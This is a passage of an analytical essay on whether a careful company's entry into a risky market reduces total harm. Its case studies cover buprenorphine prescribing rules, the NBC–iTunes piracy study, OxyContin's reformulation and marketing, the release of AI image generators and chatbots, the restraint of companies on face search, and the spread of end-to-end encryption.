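France had resisted this kind of treatment until the mid-1990s, when the spread of HIV among people who injected drugs forced a change. *French Experience with Buprenorphine* explains that the government then set up separate systems for methadone and buprenorphine, with much tighter restrictions on methadone. Only specialists could start a patient on methadone, while any family doctor could prescribe buprenorphine and ordinary pharmacies dispensed it.

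Overdose deaths fell by about 80%, though sources differ on the period. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* cites a 79% fall between 1995 and 1999, while the number of people in treatment rose by more than 95%. *Advances in the treatment of opioid use disorders* reports that heroin overdose deaths fell by four-fifths between 1994 and 2002, and that HIV infection among people who injected drugs fell from 25% in the mid-1990s to 6% in 2010. *Mortality in homeless people* reports a fall of about 80% over 20 years.

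The last of these periods is hard to reconcile with other French figures. According to *Naloxone?*, opioid overdoses killed 1.3 people per million in 2000 and 3.2 per million in 2015, an increase of 146%. If deaths fell by 79% by the end of the 1990s and then rose by 146%, they were at about half their 1995 level in 2015. This is only a rough check, because the two series may not count the same deaths, but it suggests that part of the early gain was lost.

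The French evidence also has no comparison group. Methadone became available at about the same time, and fear of HIV may have changed how people used drugs. France undercounts drug deaths as well, according to *Mortality in homeless people*. Still, deaths fell so far and so fast that easier access to treatment very likely helped. It is much less certain how much of the fall came from letting family doctors prescribe, rather than from offering treatment at all.

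More recent French data on drug deaths complicate the case for strict access. Methadone has for several years been the leading substance in these deaths, ahead of heroin and buprenorphine, even though buprenorphine is the more common treatment and easier to get. Treatment drugs were involved in 49% of deaths from drug abuse in 2020. The comparison is not fair, because methadone patients are often harder to treat, but it fits the view that buprenorphine's pharmacology protects people in a way that limiting the number of prescribers does not.

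The United States chose a tighter system. A 2000 law let doctors prescribe buprenorphine for addiction only if they obtained a waiver, which required eight hours of training. *At a Crossroads* traces how the rules then loosened. Doctors could treat only 30 patients in their first year, but from 2006 they could treat up to 100 after that. In 2016 the maximum rose to 275, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants became eligible. The government dropped the training in April 2021 for anyone treating 30 patients or fewer, and ended the waiver requirement in 2023. *Changes in Buprenorphine Prescribing in Community Health Centers* reports that only 6% of physicians had a waiver shortly before it ended.

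Supporters of reform expected a large effect. One estimate, based on the French experience, was that open prescribing could prevent more than 30,000 American overdose deaths a year. But *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* noted that it was unclear how many prescribers were using their new authority. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* examined an earlier change, the loosening of the training rule in April 2021, in 33 hard-hit communities across four states. After the change, the number of clinicians with waivers grew faster in three of the states, but generally neither the number who prescribed nor the number of patients increased.

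The French and American results can both be right, because loosening a restriction displaces more of the dangerous product only if the restriction was what kept people away. France opened access to treatment where there had been almost none. The United States relaxed a training rule in 2021, but the most willing doctors had already met it over the previous two decades. In a network of American community health centers, more than a third of clinicians were prescribing buprenorphine in 2021, while the waiver was still in force, and the odds that a clinician prescribed it had risen about sixfold since 2016. The rule evidently did not stop clinics that wanted to offer the treatment.

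### NBC leaves iTunes

The cleanest measurement of displacement concerns a much milder harm, copyright infringement. In 2007 the television network NBC fell out with Apple over prices, and on December 1 its old shows disappeared from Apple's iTunes store. Viewers could no longer download the episodes legally, but they could still download pirated copies.

Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (*Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, 2010) were already recording daily downloads from Mininova, then the most popular site for finding pirated files, when NBC left iTunes. They compared the two weeks before with the two weeks after for thousands of episodes, using the shows of ABC, CBS and Fox, which stayed on iTunes, as the comparison group. Piracy of those shows rose by 5.8%, and piracy of NBC's shows rose by a further 11.4% (margin of error 3.4% to 19.4%). Coincidence is an unlikely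 explanation, because piracy of the two groups had moved together until NBC's removal began, and the researchers found no such gap at the same time the next year.

The increase was about 48,000 pirated downloads a day, yet NBC had been selling only about 23,000 episodes a day on iTunes. Danaher and colleagues attribute this to obstacles that a new pirate faces only once, learning how the software works and perhaps overcoming some guilt. After that, each episode is free, so a former customer watches more than before. If the deterrent had applied to every download, as the fear of getting caught would, people would have pirated fewer episodes than they used to buy.

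The two-to-one ratio is uncertain, and the margin of error is wide enough that the true increase in piracy could have been smaller than NBC's former sales. The data also count files, not people. If only half of NBC's customers turned to piracy, for instance, they must have downloaded about four episodes for every one they had bought. Still, the result shows a weakness in counting displaced users one for one, because a customer kept away from the dangerous product might otherwise have used a great deal of it.

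NBC's shows returned to iTunes in September 2008. Piracy of those shows then fell by 7.7% relative to other networks' shows, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. The start of a new television season had made the figures unusually noisy. If people who have learned to pirate keep doing so, piracy should fall less when shows return than it rose when they left, but this experiment can't confirm that.

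Later studies looked at companies adding a legal source, which is closer to what an entrant does. *HITS Keynote STREAMING SHARING STEALING* (2016), a presentation at a MESA industry conference, reports that piracy of ABC's content fell 18% when the content was added to the streaming site Hulu, and piracy of one studio's older films fell 6.5% when they went on iTunes. So a legal version draws people away from piracy, but most of the piracy continues.

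A popular new product can also draw customers from sellers who were doing no harm. *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2015) found that the music service Spotify displaced both piracy and paid downloads, with one sale lost for every 137 streams. The buyers who switched from paid downloads had not been infringing copyright, so moving them to Spotify prevented no harm. A company that counted every customer it won from a competitor as harm prevented would overestimate its effect if some of those competitors were already safe.

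None of these studies tests whether entry can increase total harm. Legal viewing infringes no copyright, so the entrant adds no harm and any displacement is an improvement. For a product that carries some danger of its own, the same 6.5% or 18% displacement might not be enough to offset the harm it adds.

### OxyContin becomes harder to crush

OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma launched in 1996, is a pill that releases the opioid oxycodone slowly. People who misused it learned to crush it and snort or inject the powder, which delivered the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue began selling a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* uses internal documents to trace the company's interest in the new pill to competition and to an FDA that Purdue officials thought "increasingly risk conservative".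 Purdue was not a cautious newcomer to the market, but the change shows what can happen when a restriction affects people who already depend on the product.

The new pill worked by measures that covered only OxyContin. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* reports that poison center calls, overdose deaths and recent use connected with this form of oxycodone all fell. The effect was especially large among young people. The number of people aged 12 to 21 who started using OxyContin non-medically halved between 2010 and 2012, according to *Interventions to Reduce Opioid Use in Youth At-Risk and in Treatment*. There was no similar fall for other prescription opioids, which suggests that the new pill caused the drop.

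Many people who were already dependent moved to heroin. *Opioids and Chronic Pain*, a review of the evidence, notes that heroin deaths rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common before the change. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula based their work on this comparison between states. A general spread of heroin across the country would not obviously explain why deaths followed the earlier pattern of OxyContin misuse. The economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found that heroin deaths began to climb within about a month of the new pill's arrival. They concluded that a heroin death replaced each prescription opioid death that the change prevented, so the combined number did not fall.

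The main rival explanation is that other supplies of prescription opioids were also shrinking. States were closing "pill mills", clinics that sold prescriptions to almost anyone, and *Opioids and Chronic Pain* gives these closures more prominence than the new pill as a reason people turned to heroin. States with a lot of OxyContin misuse may also have had a lot of pill mills, so the effects of the closures could look like effects of the new pill when states are compared. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* treats the two as competing causes of overdose deaths in West Virginia. The timing of the heroin deaths fits the new pill better than the closures, but in both explanations people moved to a worse drug after losing a familiar one.

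A simple condition shows when a restriction of this kind backfires. Suppose that each user of the original product suffers an average harm of h. The restriction lowers this to c for those who stay, and turns away a share t of all users. Of the people it turns away, a share s moves to something more dangerous, with harm H each, and the others stop. The restriction lowers total harm only if:

(1 − t)·c + t·s·H < h

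For example, let h be 10, c be 5 and H be 40, and let the restriction turn away a fifth of the users. The left-hand side is then 4 + 8s, so total harm falls only if fewer than three-quarters of those turned away move to the worse drug. If the restriction turns away two-fifths, the limit drops to about 44%. The condition assumes all users were equally at risk before the change, so it makes a restriction look better than it is when the restriction mainly turns away the heaviest users, as the Dutch gambling limits seem to have done.

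This calculation covers only people who were using the product when it changed, and leaves out the teenagers who never started. They would benefit over many years, while the heroin deaths came quickly, so a study that stops after a few years will make the new pill look worse than it might eventually turn out to be. But many of those teenagers might never have become dependent anyway.

### Why people use the dangerous product

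A restricted product attracts the users of a dangerous one if it keeps whatever they were using the dangerous one for. Similarity in other respects is a poor guide to whether they will switch. The new OxyContin was the same medicine as the old one for patients who swallowed it whole, but people who had injected the old one found heroin a closer substitute than the new pill. When iTunes stopped carrying NBC's shows, Amazon's DVD sales of those shows did not change, even though the discs were legal and had the same episodes. People who wanted a download evidently did not want a box set.

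Celgene had an unusual advantage because its thalidomide was the same molecule as the smuggled drug, and the restrictions concerned pregnancy, which had nothing to do with why patients wanted the drug. Most patients gave up only some time. The restriction on OxyContin, however, removed the feature that the most endangered users wanted. Purdue could hardly have avoided this, since that feature was also what made the drug dangerous. A company in this position should expect its restricted product to keep the users who were at less risk and lose many of the others.

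The next step for those other users depends largely on what they can get. The FDA gave patients a legal source of thalidomide and also took the illegal clubs to court, which a company could not have done on its own. Nobody managed anything comparable with heroin, which was cheap and widely available in 2010.

Buprenorphine was the safer alternative to heroin, but in 2010 American rules limited each approved doctor to 100 buprenorphine patients and barred nurse practitioners from prescribing it for addiction. Easier access to treatment might have reached some of the people who gave up OxyContin when it was reformulated, as it seems to have reached heroin users in France. The weak response to the loosening of the training rule in 2021 gives reason to doubt that changing the prescribing rules alone would have been enough. Clinics would also have had to be ready for these patients when the old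 pill disappeared.

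## Bringing in new users and new sellers

Customers who give up a more dangerous product are only one side of the account. Entry can also bring in people who would otherwise have used nothing, and companies that would otherwise have stayed out. The costliest newcomers are those who end up with a rival, counted as G in the equation for the change in harm. If the rivals' products stay as dangerous as before, entry lowers total harm only when:

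G/C < d − c/h

In the earlier example, half of the entrant's customers came from rivals and its product was a fifth as harmful as theirs, so the right-hand side is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. Entry raises total harm if rivals gain more than three new users for every ten customers the entrant has.

An entrant can enlarge a category in three ways. First, it can reassure people who avoided a product because they thought it dangerous. They may try a version sold as safer, and may start to think better of the whole category. Second, by attracting customers, it can show investors and rivals that demand exists. Third, it can show that the product can be built. Engineers try harder once they know this, and anything the company publishes about its methods saves them time. A company can have this third effect without selling anything, so staying out of the market does not always prevent it.

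### OxyContin's claim to be safer

The best measurements of how reassurance about safety affects the size of a market come from Purdue Pharma, which was not a cautious company. It launched OxyContin in 1996 with false claims about the drug's safety, backed by a large sales force, and in 2007 it paid more than $600 million in fines for misleading advertising. Its conduct doesn't show how a careful company would behave.

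OxyContin's FDA-approved label said that the pill's slow release "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, by Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021), reports that this statement became central to the drug's marketing. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* notes that the FDA had considered less frequent dosing the drug's only advantage over ordinary oxycodone. Purdue's sales representatives repeated the label's claim to family doctors and urged them to prescribe the drug for lasting pain from causes other than cancer, a use that opioid makers had barely pursued. Prescriptions for OxyContin rose from about 317,000 in 1996 to 7.2 million in 2001.

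That rise alone does not show how much of the growth Purdue caused, because attitudes were already changing and professional bodies were telling doctors to treat pain more aggressively. Alpert and colleagues separated Purdue's effect from these other changes by comparing states. In 1996 five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) had "triplicate" rules, which made doctors write prescriptions for the most tightly controlled drugs on special three-copy forms. The doctor and the pharmacy each kept a copy, and the third went to a state agency that looked for irregularities. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Purdue's focus groups in 1995 found that doctors in triplicate states would hardly ever prescribe OxyContin, and the research report recommended promoting it only in other states.

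By 2000 the other states were receiving more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states. Before the launch, drug overdose deaths had followed similar trends in both groups and were somewhat more common in the triplicate states. Within a few years they were more common in the other states.

| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year in states without triplicate rules | Increase over the expected rate |
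|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

After Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush in 2010, the deaths increasingly involved heroin and fentanyl. Alpert and colleagues estimate that if the more exposed states had started with triplicate rules, they would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths over the whole period.

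Four of the five states are among the largest in the country, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the gap persisted when the researchers compared only the biggest states, or only counties in big cities. Suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease did not follow the same pattern, which is evidence against a general rise in despair as the explanation. The researchers also looked for any other five states whose overdose deaths had grown as slowly in all three periods, and found none.

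The forms themselves do not seem to explain most of the difference in overdose deaths. Indiana and Michigan had dropped their triplicate rules in 1994, two years before OxyContin's launch, and their overdose deaths then rose almost exactly as they did in states that had never had such rules. All five triplicate states had abandoned the forms by 2004, but their deaths kept growing more slowly. Alpert and colleagues conclude that the main cause was marketing. Purdue aimed its sales visits at doctors who already prescribed a lot, so states where prescribing started low continued to get less marketing. Data on the company's early spending by state are not available to confirm this, but between 2013 and 2016 it still spent 44% to 71% more per resident on OxyContin-related meals, travel and gifts for doctors in the states without triplicate rules.

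For a cautious entrant, the most relevant finding is the effect on rival products. Prescriptions for other oxycodone drugs paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance program, were level between the two groups of states before 1996, then rose in the states where Purdue was promoting OxyContin. Supplies of hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that the triplicate rules did not cover, stayed nearly identical in the two groups. So Purdue seems to have made doctors more comfortable with oxycodone in general, and its competitors gained customers without paying for the promotion. A truthful safety claim about one brand could have the same effect, because the effect depends on what people conclude about the category, not on whether the claim is true. It is less clear how much harm the extra prescriptions did. In surveys from 2004 to 2013, people in the more exposed states reported more misuse of OxyContin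 but no more misuse of other painkillers.

Alpert and colleagues estimate that OxyContin accounts for 79% of the rise in the national overdose death rate since 1996, and that without it the rate would not have passed its 1995 level until 2006. These figures are less certain than the comparison between states, because the triplicate states had OxyContin too, so the researchers had to extrapolate to a country with none. The study also does not account for the value of pain relief. And since every state had the same label, it cannot separate the effect of the safety claim from that of the sales visits, the high doses and the gifts. Still, it suggests that restricting promotion can reduce harm more than it appears to, because a careful firm that promotes its product less will bring fewer new people into the category, even though it will also win fewer users from its rivals.

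### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OxyContin brought in users, but a better test of whether a restricted product brings in sellers is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's system for making pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI announced it in April 2022 and limited both what it would draw and who could use it. The company first admitted 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people, then about 1,000 people a week (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). On July 20 it began charging for the service and inviting a million people from the waiting list (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022).

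A waiting list that long keeps the product from most people, but from its length, every competitor can see that a million customers want the product and can't have it. The pictures that early users posted online also advertised the product.

On August 22 a start-up called Stability AI, working with academic researchers, released Stable Diffusion, an image generator of roughly comparable quality, as an open-weight model. Anyone could download its files, run it on a good home computer and switch off the filter meant to block sexual images. OpenAI dropped DALL·E's waiting list five weeks later, on September 28, when the system had 1.5 million users making two million images a day. That day, *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (mjtsai, 2022) reproduced a comment saying DALL·E had "missed the boat" while Stable Diffusion and another rival, Midjourney, appeared. By November 3, DALL·E had more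 than three million users and outside developers could build it into their own products, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

OpenAI was already phasing out its waiting list when Stable Diffusion came out. It had been widening access since the spring, and a month before Stable Diffusion's release it had committed itself to admitting a million more users. The release may have hurried the end of the list, but the dates only partly support the interpretation that a careful company proved the market, a careless one took it, and the careful one then gave up its caution.

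Stable Diffusion's creators also didn't need DALL·E 2 to show them that such an image generator could be built. They had published their main method in December 2021, some months before OpenAI announced DALL·E 2. They did use earlier work from OpenAI. The first version of Stable Diffusion interpreted users' descriptions with part of CLIP, a model linking words and images that OpenAI had released for free when it announced the original DALL·E. OpenAI's largest contribution to its least restricted rival therefore came from its published research, before it had an image product on sale. Anthropic drew the relevant lesson in 2023, when it said that it generally does not publish work on making AI more capable, and tries to be careful about demonstrating such abilities even without publishing.

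The evidence for proof of demand is better, though it concerns a different company. In December 2022, the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz described an internal Google memo and a recording, and reported that managers had told employees to build image-generation products like DALL·E. Google already had research systems that could do this but had kept them from the public. It seems to have found a competitor's three million users a stronger reason to release such a product than anything its own researchers had shown it.

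By 2026, image generation was an ordinary feature of the large chatbots. The worst public scandal about it came from xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, the year after DALL·E 2 appeared. xAI had built its Grok chatbot into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, X users discovered that Grok would edit a photograph of a woman to show her in a bikini or transparent clothes. They made huge numbers of these pictures of real women, and some of children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time, British and European regulators opened investigations, and X restricted the feature.

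Only a little of this harm can be attributed to DALL·E 2. When Grok first offered image generation, in 2024, it used a model from Black Forest Labs, a company founded by some of Stable Diffusion's creators. xAI later replaced it with its own model. If there is a link from 2022 to Grok, it is the open release of Stable Diffusion. The method was already in print and Midjourney was close behind, so nearly all of the growth in image generation would probably have happened without DALL·E 2, perhaps some months later. But OpenAI's restrictions on its own system did not protect the women on X, because the harm came from xAI, the seller with the weakest rules, which also had a social network on which to spread the images.

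### ChatGPT and the Claude that Anthropic held back

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 as a "research preview", with no waiting list. Willison (2023) quotes an account in which many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not know the launch had happened. Those who did know bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

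If OpenAI's own staff could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, even a careful company planning a small, quiet entry can't be expected to know in advance how much demand its product will reveal. The modest label did not limit the attention OpenAI's product got, because that attention came from the people who tried it.

Google had little to learn from ChatGPT about whether such a chatbot was feasible, because its researchers had invented ChatGPT's underlying technology and it had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had shown to a small number of people. Shortly after ChatGPT launched, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, answered that a company of its size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor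 to ChatGPT*.

That position did not last long. Before the end of December, management had declared a "code red" and moved people from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help build and release new AI products. *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, a January 2023 New York Times report in Deccan Herald, describes a plan to unveil more than 20 products that year. Google still prioritized accuracy and safety for the chatbot in its search engine, but it accepted a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as hateful or dangerous output rather than prevent them. *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI* quotes another Times passage, which describes a "Green Lane" that pushed fairness and ethics reviewers to approve products faster.

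Pichai's later account of the change fits reassurance better than proof of demand. In October 2025, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he said LaMDA still had many faults in 2022 and that people would not have been "okay with Google putting out that product". He was excited when ChatGPT came out because he knew "the window had shifted". Millions of people had tried a chatbot that made things up and had liked it. ChatGPT therefore reassured a seller as well as users, by showing Google that the public would forgive faults it had expected to be punished for.

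Someone else would probably have released a popular chatbot anyway, somewhere between a few months and a year or two later. Pichai said Google would probably have launched its own "maybe a few months down the line". He has an obvious reason to say that his company was nearly ready, and Google's statements in December 2022 did not suggest that it was about to launch. But several companies were working on the same thing, and by January the start-ups You.com and Perplexity were offering search engines that answered questions in conversation.

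Even a few months can matter when the category becomes large. Suppose a product's use will eventually level off at N users, and an entrant brings the whole rise forward by T years without changing where it ends. The extra use, summed over all the years, is:

T × N

If a product ends up with 100 million users, launching it three months earlier adds 25 million user-years. Whether that matters depends on the harm per user-year, which may be higher than average in those months because early versions have the crudest safeguards. An early start also leaves less time to prepare for a possible catastrophe from more capable systems, and user-years don't measure that harm.

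The same calculation applies in reverse to a company that holds a product back, as Anthropic did with its first Claude. *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME magazine article by Perrigo, reports that Dario Amodei decided not to release it in the summer of 2022 because he feared setting off a race. Anthropic then had about 50 people, and the chatbot was more powerful than anything he had seen. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and Claude went on sale in March 2023.

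In a podcast interview reported by NDTV in February 2026, Amodei said that once another company had started the race, Anthropic was free to release its model, "but probably the world gained a few months". He thought holding the model back had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

The delay could have gained little more than three months, because withholding a product only postpones a race until another company is ready to start one. It may have achieved less, since ChatGPT became a sensation partly through luck, and a release by a tiny, little-known start-up might have passed almost unnoticed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also kept improving their models in private during those months, so the delay mainly postponed the public excitement and the investment that followed it. Some outsiders suspect that OpenAI employees had heard how good Claude was, and that this helped persuade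 the company to release ChatGPT. That is speculation, but if it is right, Claude helped start the race even though Anthropic had withheld it.

It is also hard to say who used the time. Anthropic did more safety testing, but governments did nothing because they didn't know there was anything to prepare for. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to the risks. A few months' delay before a public launch is less useful if governments have no warning of what is coming. Anthropic could perhaps have given them some warning by telling officials what it had built, although word would then have been more likely to reach its competitors.

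The clearest gain was to Anthropic's reputation. Many people who worried about AI took the decision as a sign that the company would put safety ahead of money, and they trusted Amodei more than other executives who gave similar warnings. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

Perrigo thought in 2024 that holding Claude back had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But by November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public, Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, was describing it as a $1.5 trillion company whose founders had told investors they were prepared to make the same decision again. This weakens the common claim that a company which lets a rival go first will be left with no influence. It is only one case, though, and companies that waited and then failed are less likely to be written about.

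### Face search

Google and Facebook made a similar choice about face search and kept to it for much longer. Face search takes a photograph of a stranger and finds other pictures of that person online, and often a name. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, who had recently stepped down as Google's chief executive, said it was the one technology Google had built and then decided to stop, according to GZERO Media's *Your face is all over the internet*. He was especially worried about combining it with phone tracking. Facebook had also been working on face recognition since about 2010. The journalist Kashmir Hill, who wrote a book on the subject, argues in Fast Company Middle East that the two companies, though not usually known for protecting people's privacy, did so by holding the technology back.

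Besides holding back from selling face search themselves, large technology companies bought small ones that worked on face recognition. Google bought Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, and Apple bought Polar Rose. Whatever the motive, each purchase removed a firm that might have put face search on the market.

Smaller companies eventually offered face search. PimEyes, which began in Poland in 2017, is open to the public. Clearview AI sells mainly to police forces and was almost unknown until Hill wrote about it in January 2020. She told EFF, a digital rights group, that Clearview then had three billion faces in its database, collected without consent from sites such as Facebook, Instagram, Venmo and LinkedIn, and that the number later reached 30 billion. Facebook had declined to sell face search, but it still hosted a good part of the photos that Clearview used.

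The delay was therefore between six and nine years, depending on which seller is counted. Google and Facebook were not responsible for all of it. In 2011 a small firm would have struggled to build a good face search, because the neural-network methods that later made it cheap were not yet public. Schmidt's remark may also have helped later firms a little by telling them that the technology worked. But Google and Facebook could have launched years before anyone else, and to far more users.

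The face search case differs from Claude's mostly in whether another company was ready to release a similar product. In 2022 at least three companies had a capable chatbot, and one of them was willing to release it. The companies that had good face search in 2011 all had valuable reputations to protect, and no other seller was close to matching them.

Those who think careful firms should enter will point out that when these firms stayed out, companies with much less to lose entered instead. PimEyes's rules allow people to search only for themselves or for someone who has agreed to it, but Michigan Public (2023) reported that nothing stops a customer from searching for anyone. Its owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, answered that "people are not as terrible as sometimes we like to imagine". PimEyes did block access from 27 countries, including China, Iran and Russia, for fear that governments would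 use it to find protesters. This is a real restriction, but Google's lawyers would probably have demanded much more.

Still, a restricted face search from Google probably would not have reduced the harm. In 2011 it would have had hardly any dangerous rivals to take users from, so the displacement share would have been close to zero, with nearly all its use being new. By 2020 there were rivals, but the natural safeguard is to let people search only for faces whose owners have consented, and Clearview's customers pay for the names of people who have not. A restricted version would have suited people checking where their own pictures had appeared, but would have drawn few police forces or stalkers away from those rivals. It would also have made face search familiar to hundreds of millions of people. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported Hill's example of how people might then use it, in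 which someone bumps into a stranger on a train, photographs them and posts complaints about them by name.

The years of delay also did more good than the months Anthropic gained, because lawmakers used some of them. When Clearview became known, European data protection law was already in force, and an Illinois law on biometric data gave campaigners grounds to sue. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private buyers in the United States. The European Union has since banned building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Such rules are also easier to enforce against a company the size of Clearview than they would have been against Google with an established product.

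Even so, Clearview was still selling to American police and federal agencies in 2025, with a database that had grown to tens of billions of images. The large companies' restraint may not last. Facebook switched off its face recognition system in 2021 but kept the code, and SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes Hill's judgment that the company could "bide its time until some other company broke through". In early 2026 the American press reported that Meta, Facebook's parent company, was planning to put face recognition into its smart glasses. If it does, the product will reach far more people than PimEyes or Clearview has, and the smaller companies will already have taken most of the public anger that Google and Facebook once feared.

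## Setting a standard that other firms copy

A careful firm can protect many more people when rivals copy its standard than it does through its own product. In the earlier example, total harm fell by a further 1,600 units when the rivals cut their harm per user from 10 to 8, and all of that reduction was among people who never used the entrant's product.

If those figures are annual and the entrant's example brings the rivals' adoption of a safeguard forward by T years, the harm prevented is:

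T × (Q − dC) × (h − h′)

With 800 users still at the rivals, a head start of two years prevents 2 × 800 × 2, or 3,200 units.

Firms copy a safeguard for several reasons. It may be available as a free component that engineers can add to their products, or customers may ask for it. A firm without it may look careless beside one that has it, which matters most when recruits, journalists or governments compare the two. A company that controls something the others depend on, such as a web browser, can penalize firms that don't adopt the safeguard. Lawmakers may also make the leading firms' practice a legal requirement. S.T.E.P.S., Celgene's system for thalidomide, became a model for later American drug-safety programs.

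### From Signal to WhatsApp

The best example of a small organization changing much larger ones comes from messaging. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can read it. The company that carries the message can't read it, and neither can a hacker who breaks into its servers.

Open Whisper Systems, a small group funded by grants and donations, made a free encrypted messaging app called Signal. It also published the app's encryption method, the Signal Protocol, for others to use. Signal had "millions of users" in 2016, according to The Washington Post's *WhatsApp Announces Full Encryption on All Platforms* (2016). WhatsApp, owned by Facebook (now Meta), had about a billion.

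In April 2016, *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (moxie0, 2016) announced that every WhatsApp message and call now used the protocol, provided both people had the latest version. Its author, Moxie Marlinspike, had founded Open Whisper Systems. The work had taken about a year and covered seven kinds of phone. Encryption was on by default, and EFF wrote that week that hundreds of millions of people were using end-to-end encryption for the first time. The Signal Protocol had probably reached more than a hundred times as many people through WhatsApp as through Signal's own app.

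It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without Signal. Apple had encrypted iMessage end to end since 2011, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had made large technology companies anxious to look trustworthy. WhatsApp's chief executive, Jan Koum, said publicly that he cared about privacy because he had grown up in the Soviet Union. He might well have encrypted WhatsApp without Signal, but he would have had to pay people to design a protocol, and few people could do that well. Signal most likely made the change happen earlier and the encryption better.

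Facebook Messenger used the same free component but took much longer. It offered end-to-end encryption as an option from 2016 but made it the default only in December 2023. Crisan (2023), who ran Messenger, explained in *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* that the company had needed to rebuild Messenger's features "from the ground up", and said the change would take months to reach all of its more than one billion users. Critics quoted in Popular Science's *Default end-to-end encryption is finally coming to Messenger and Facebook* suspected that the company also delayed because readable messages are valuable for advertising. WhatsApp did not sell advertising in 2016, so encryption cost it little revenue.

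Both explanations suggest that a company could adopt the protocol for free but still had to deal with the effect on every part of its product that relied on reading messages.

### Instagram reverses course

Meta had also promised to encrypt Instagram direct messages by default but never did. Some users instead got an option that, according to the Internet Society, they had to turn on separately for each chat. Meta removed that option on May 8, 2026, saying that very few people had used it.

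EFF replied that few people knew about the option and that turning it on took four steps. *Built to fail* (Sifaoui, 2026) added that Meta had offered it only in some regions, and argued that low use was the expected result. This seems right. WhatsApp never had to persuade a billion people to choose encryption, and there is no reason to think most of them would have. A rival that copies a safeguard as an option can truthfully say it has the safeguard while barely changing how people use its product.

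Other companies have moved both ways on encryption. Gioino (2026) reported in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* that TikTok would not encrypt messages end to end either. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest protection for cloud backups from new British users, reportedly because the British government had secretly demanded access. But in *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*, Klosowski (2026) welcomed Apple and Google's decision to support end-to-end encryption for RCS, the successor to ordinary text messages. WhatsApp, which now has more than three billion users, remains encrypted by default, as do personal chats on Messenger. EFF noted in May that Messenger's group chats did not yet have default encryption.

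The standard has spread very widely, but firms may still drop it. The risk of embarrassment had some influence on Meta when it was making promises, but it did not stop Meta from publicly abandoning one.

### The case against default encryption

Many police forces and child-safety groups think the spread of default encryption has done harm. In April 2024 the European Police Chiefs warned that default encryption could stop companies from handing over a suspect's data when legally required and from looking for illegal activity on their own services. The crimes that concerned them included terrorism, human trafficking and child sexual abuse, according to eucrim's *Law Enforcement Experts*. The National Crime Agency, a British police body, said Meta had until then acted responsibly by reporting suspected abuse.

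The main evidence comes from NCMEC, the American clearinghouse to which technology companies report child sexual exploitation. According to the NZ Herald, reported incidents fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 29.2 million in 2024, even after NCMEC corrected for a new practice of bundling related reports. Facebook accounted for the largest fall. NCMEC's *Briefly* called Facebook's encryption the "likeliest factor".

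That is good evidence that Meta now sees less. It doesn't show whether more children are being abused, or how many of the missing reports would have led to an arrest. In a New Mexico lawsuit over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram, the commander of a state police unit testified that most of Meta's tips were "junk tips", according to PPC Land (2026). *Meta's Exploitation Reporting Needs Work, NM Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026) reports that a child-protection executive told the same court that both poor reporting by Meta and encryption had made it harder to give police reports they could act on. The loss of seven million incidents therefore means the loss of an unknown but much smaller number of useful leads. Since each lead could involve a child in danger, the loss could still be serious.

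In the Eighth Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2026), a Nevada judge found that Meta had probably misled the public by calling encryption safe for children while its own staff were warning of the dangers. She noted that Meta does not use encryption on Messenger Kids. She ordered Meta to stop making misleading statements to young Nevadans about its safety, but refused to make it turn off default encryption for minors, because a law against deception did not justify that remedy. She also said the evidence was mixed on whether encryption had hampered the police. In *Attorney General Ford Announces Win in Case Against Meta* (2026), Nevada Attorney General Aaron Ford said that Meta "intentionally hid information" parents needed.

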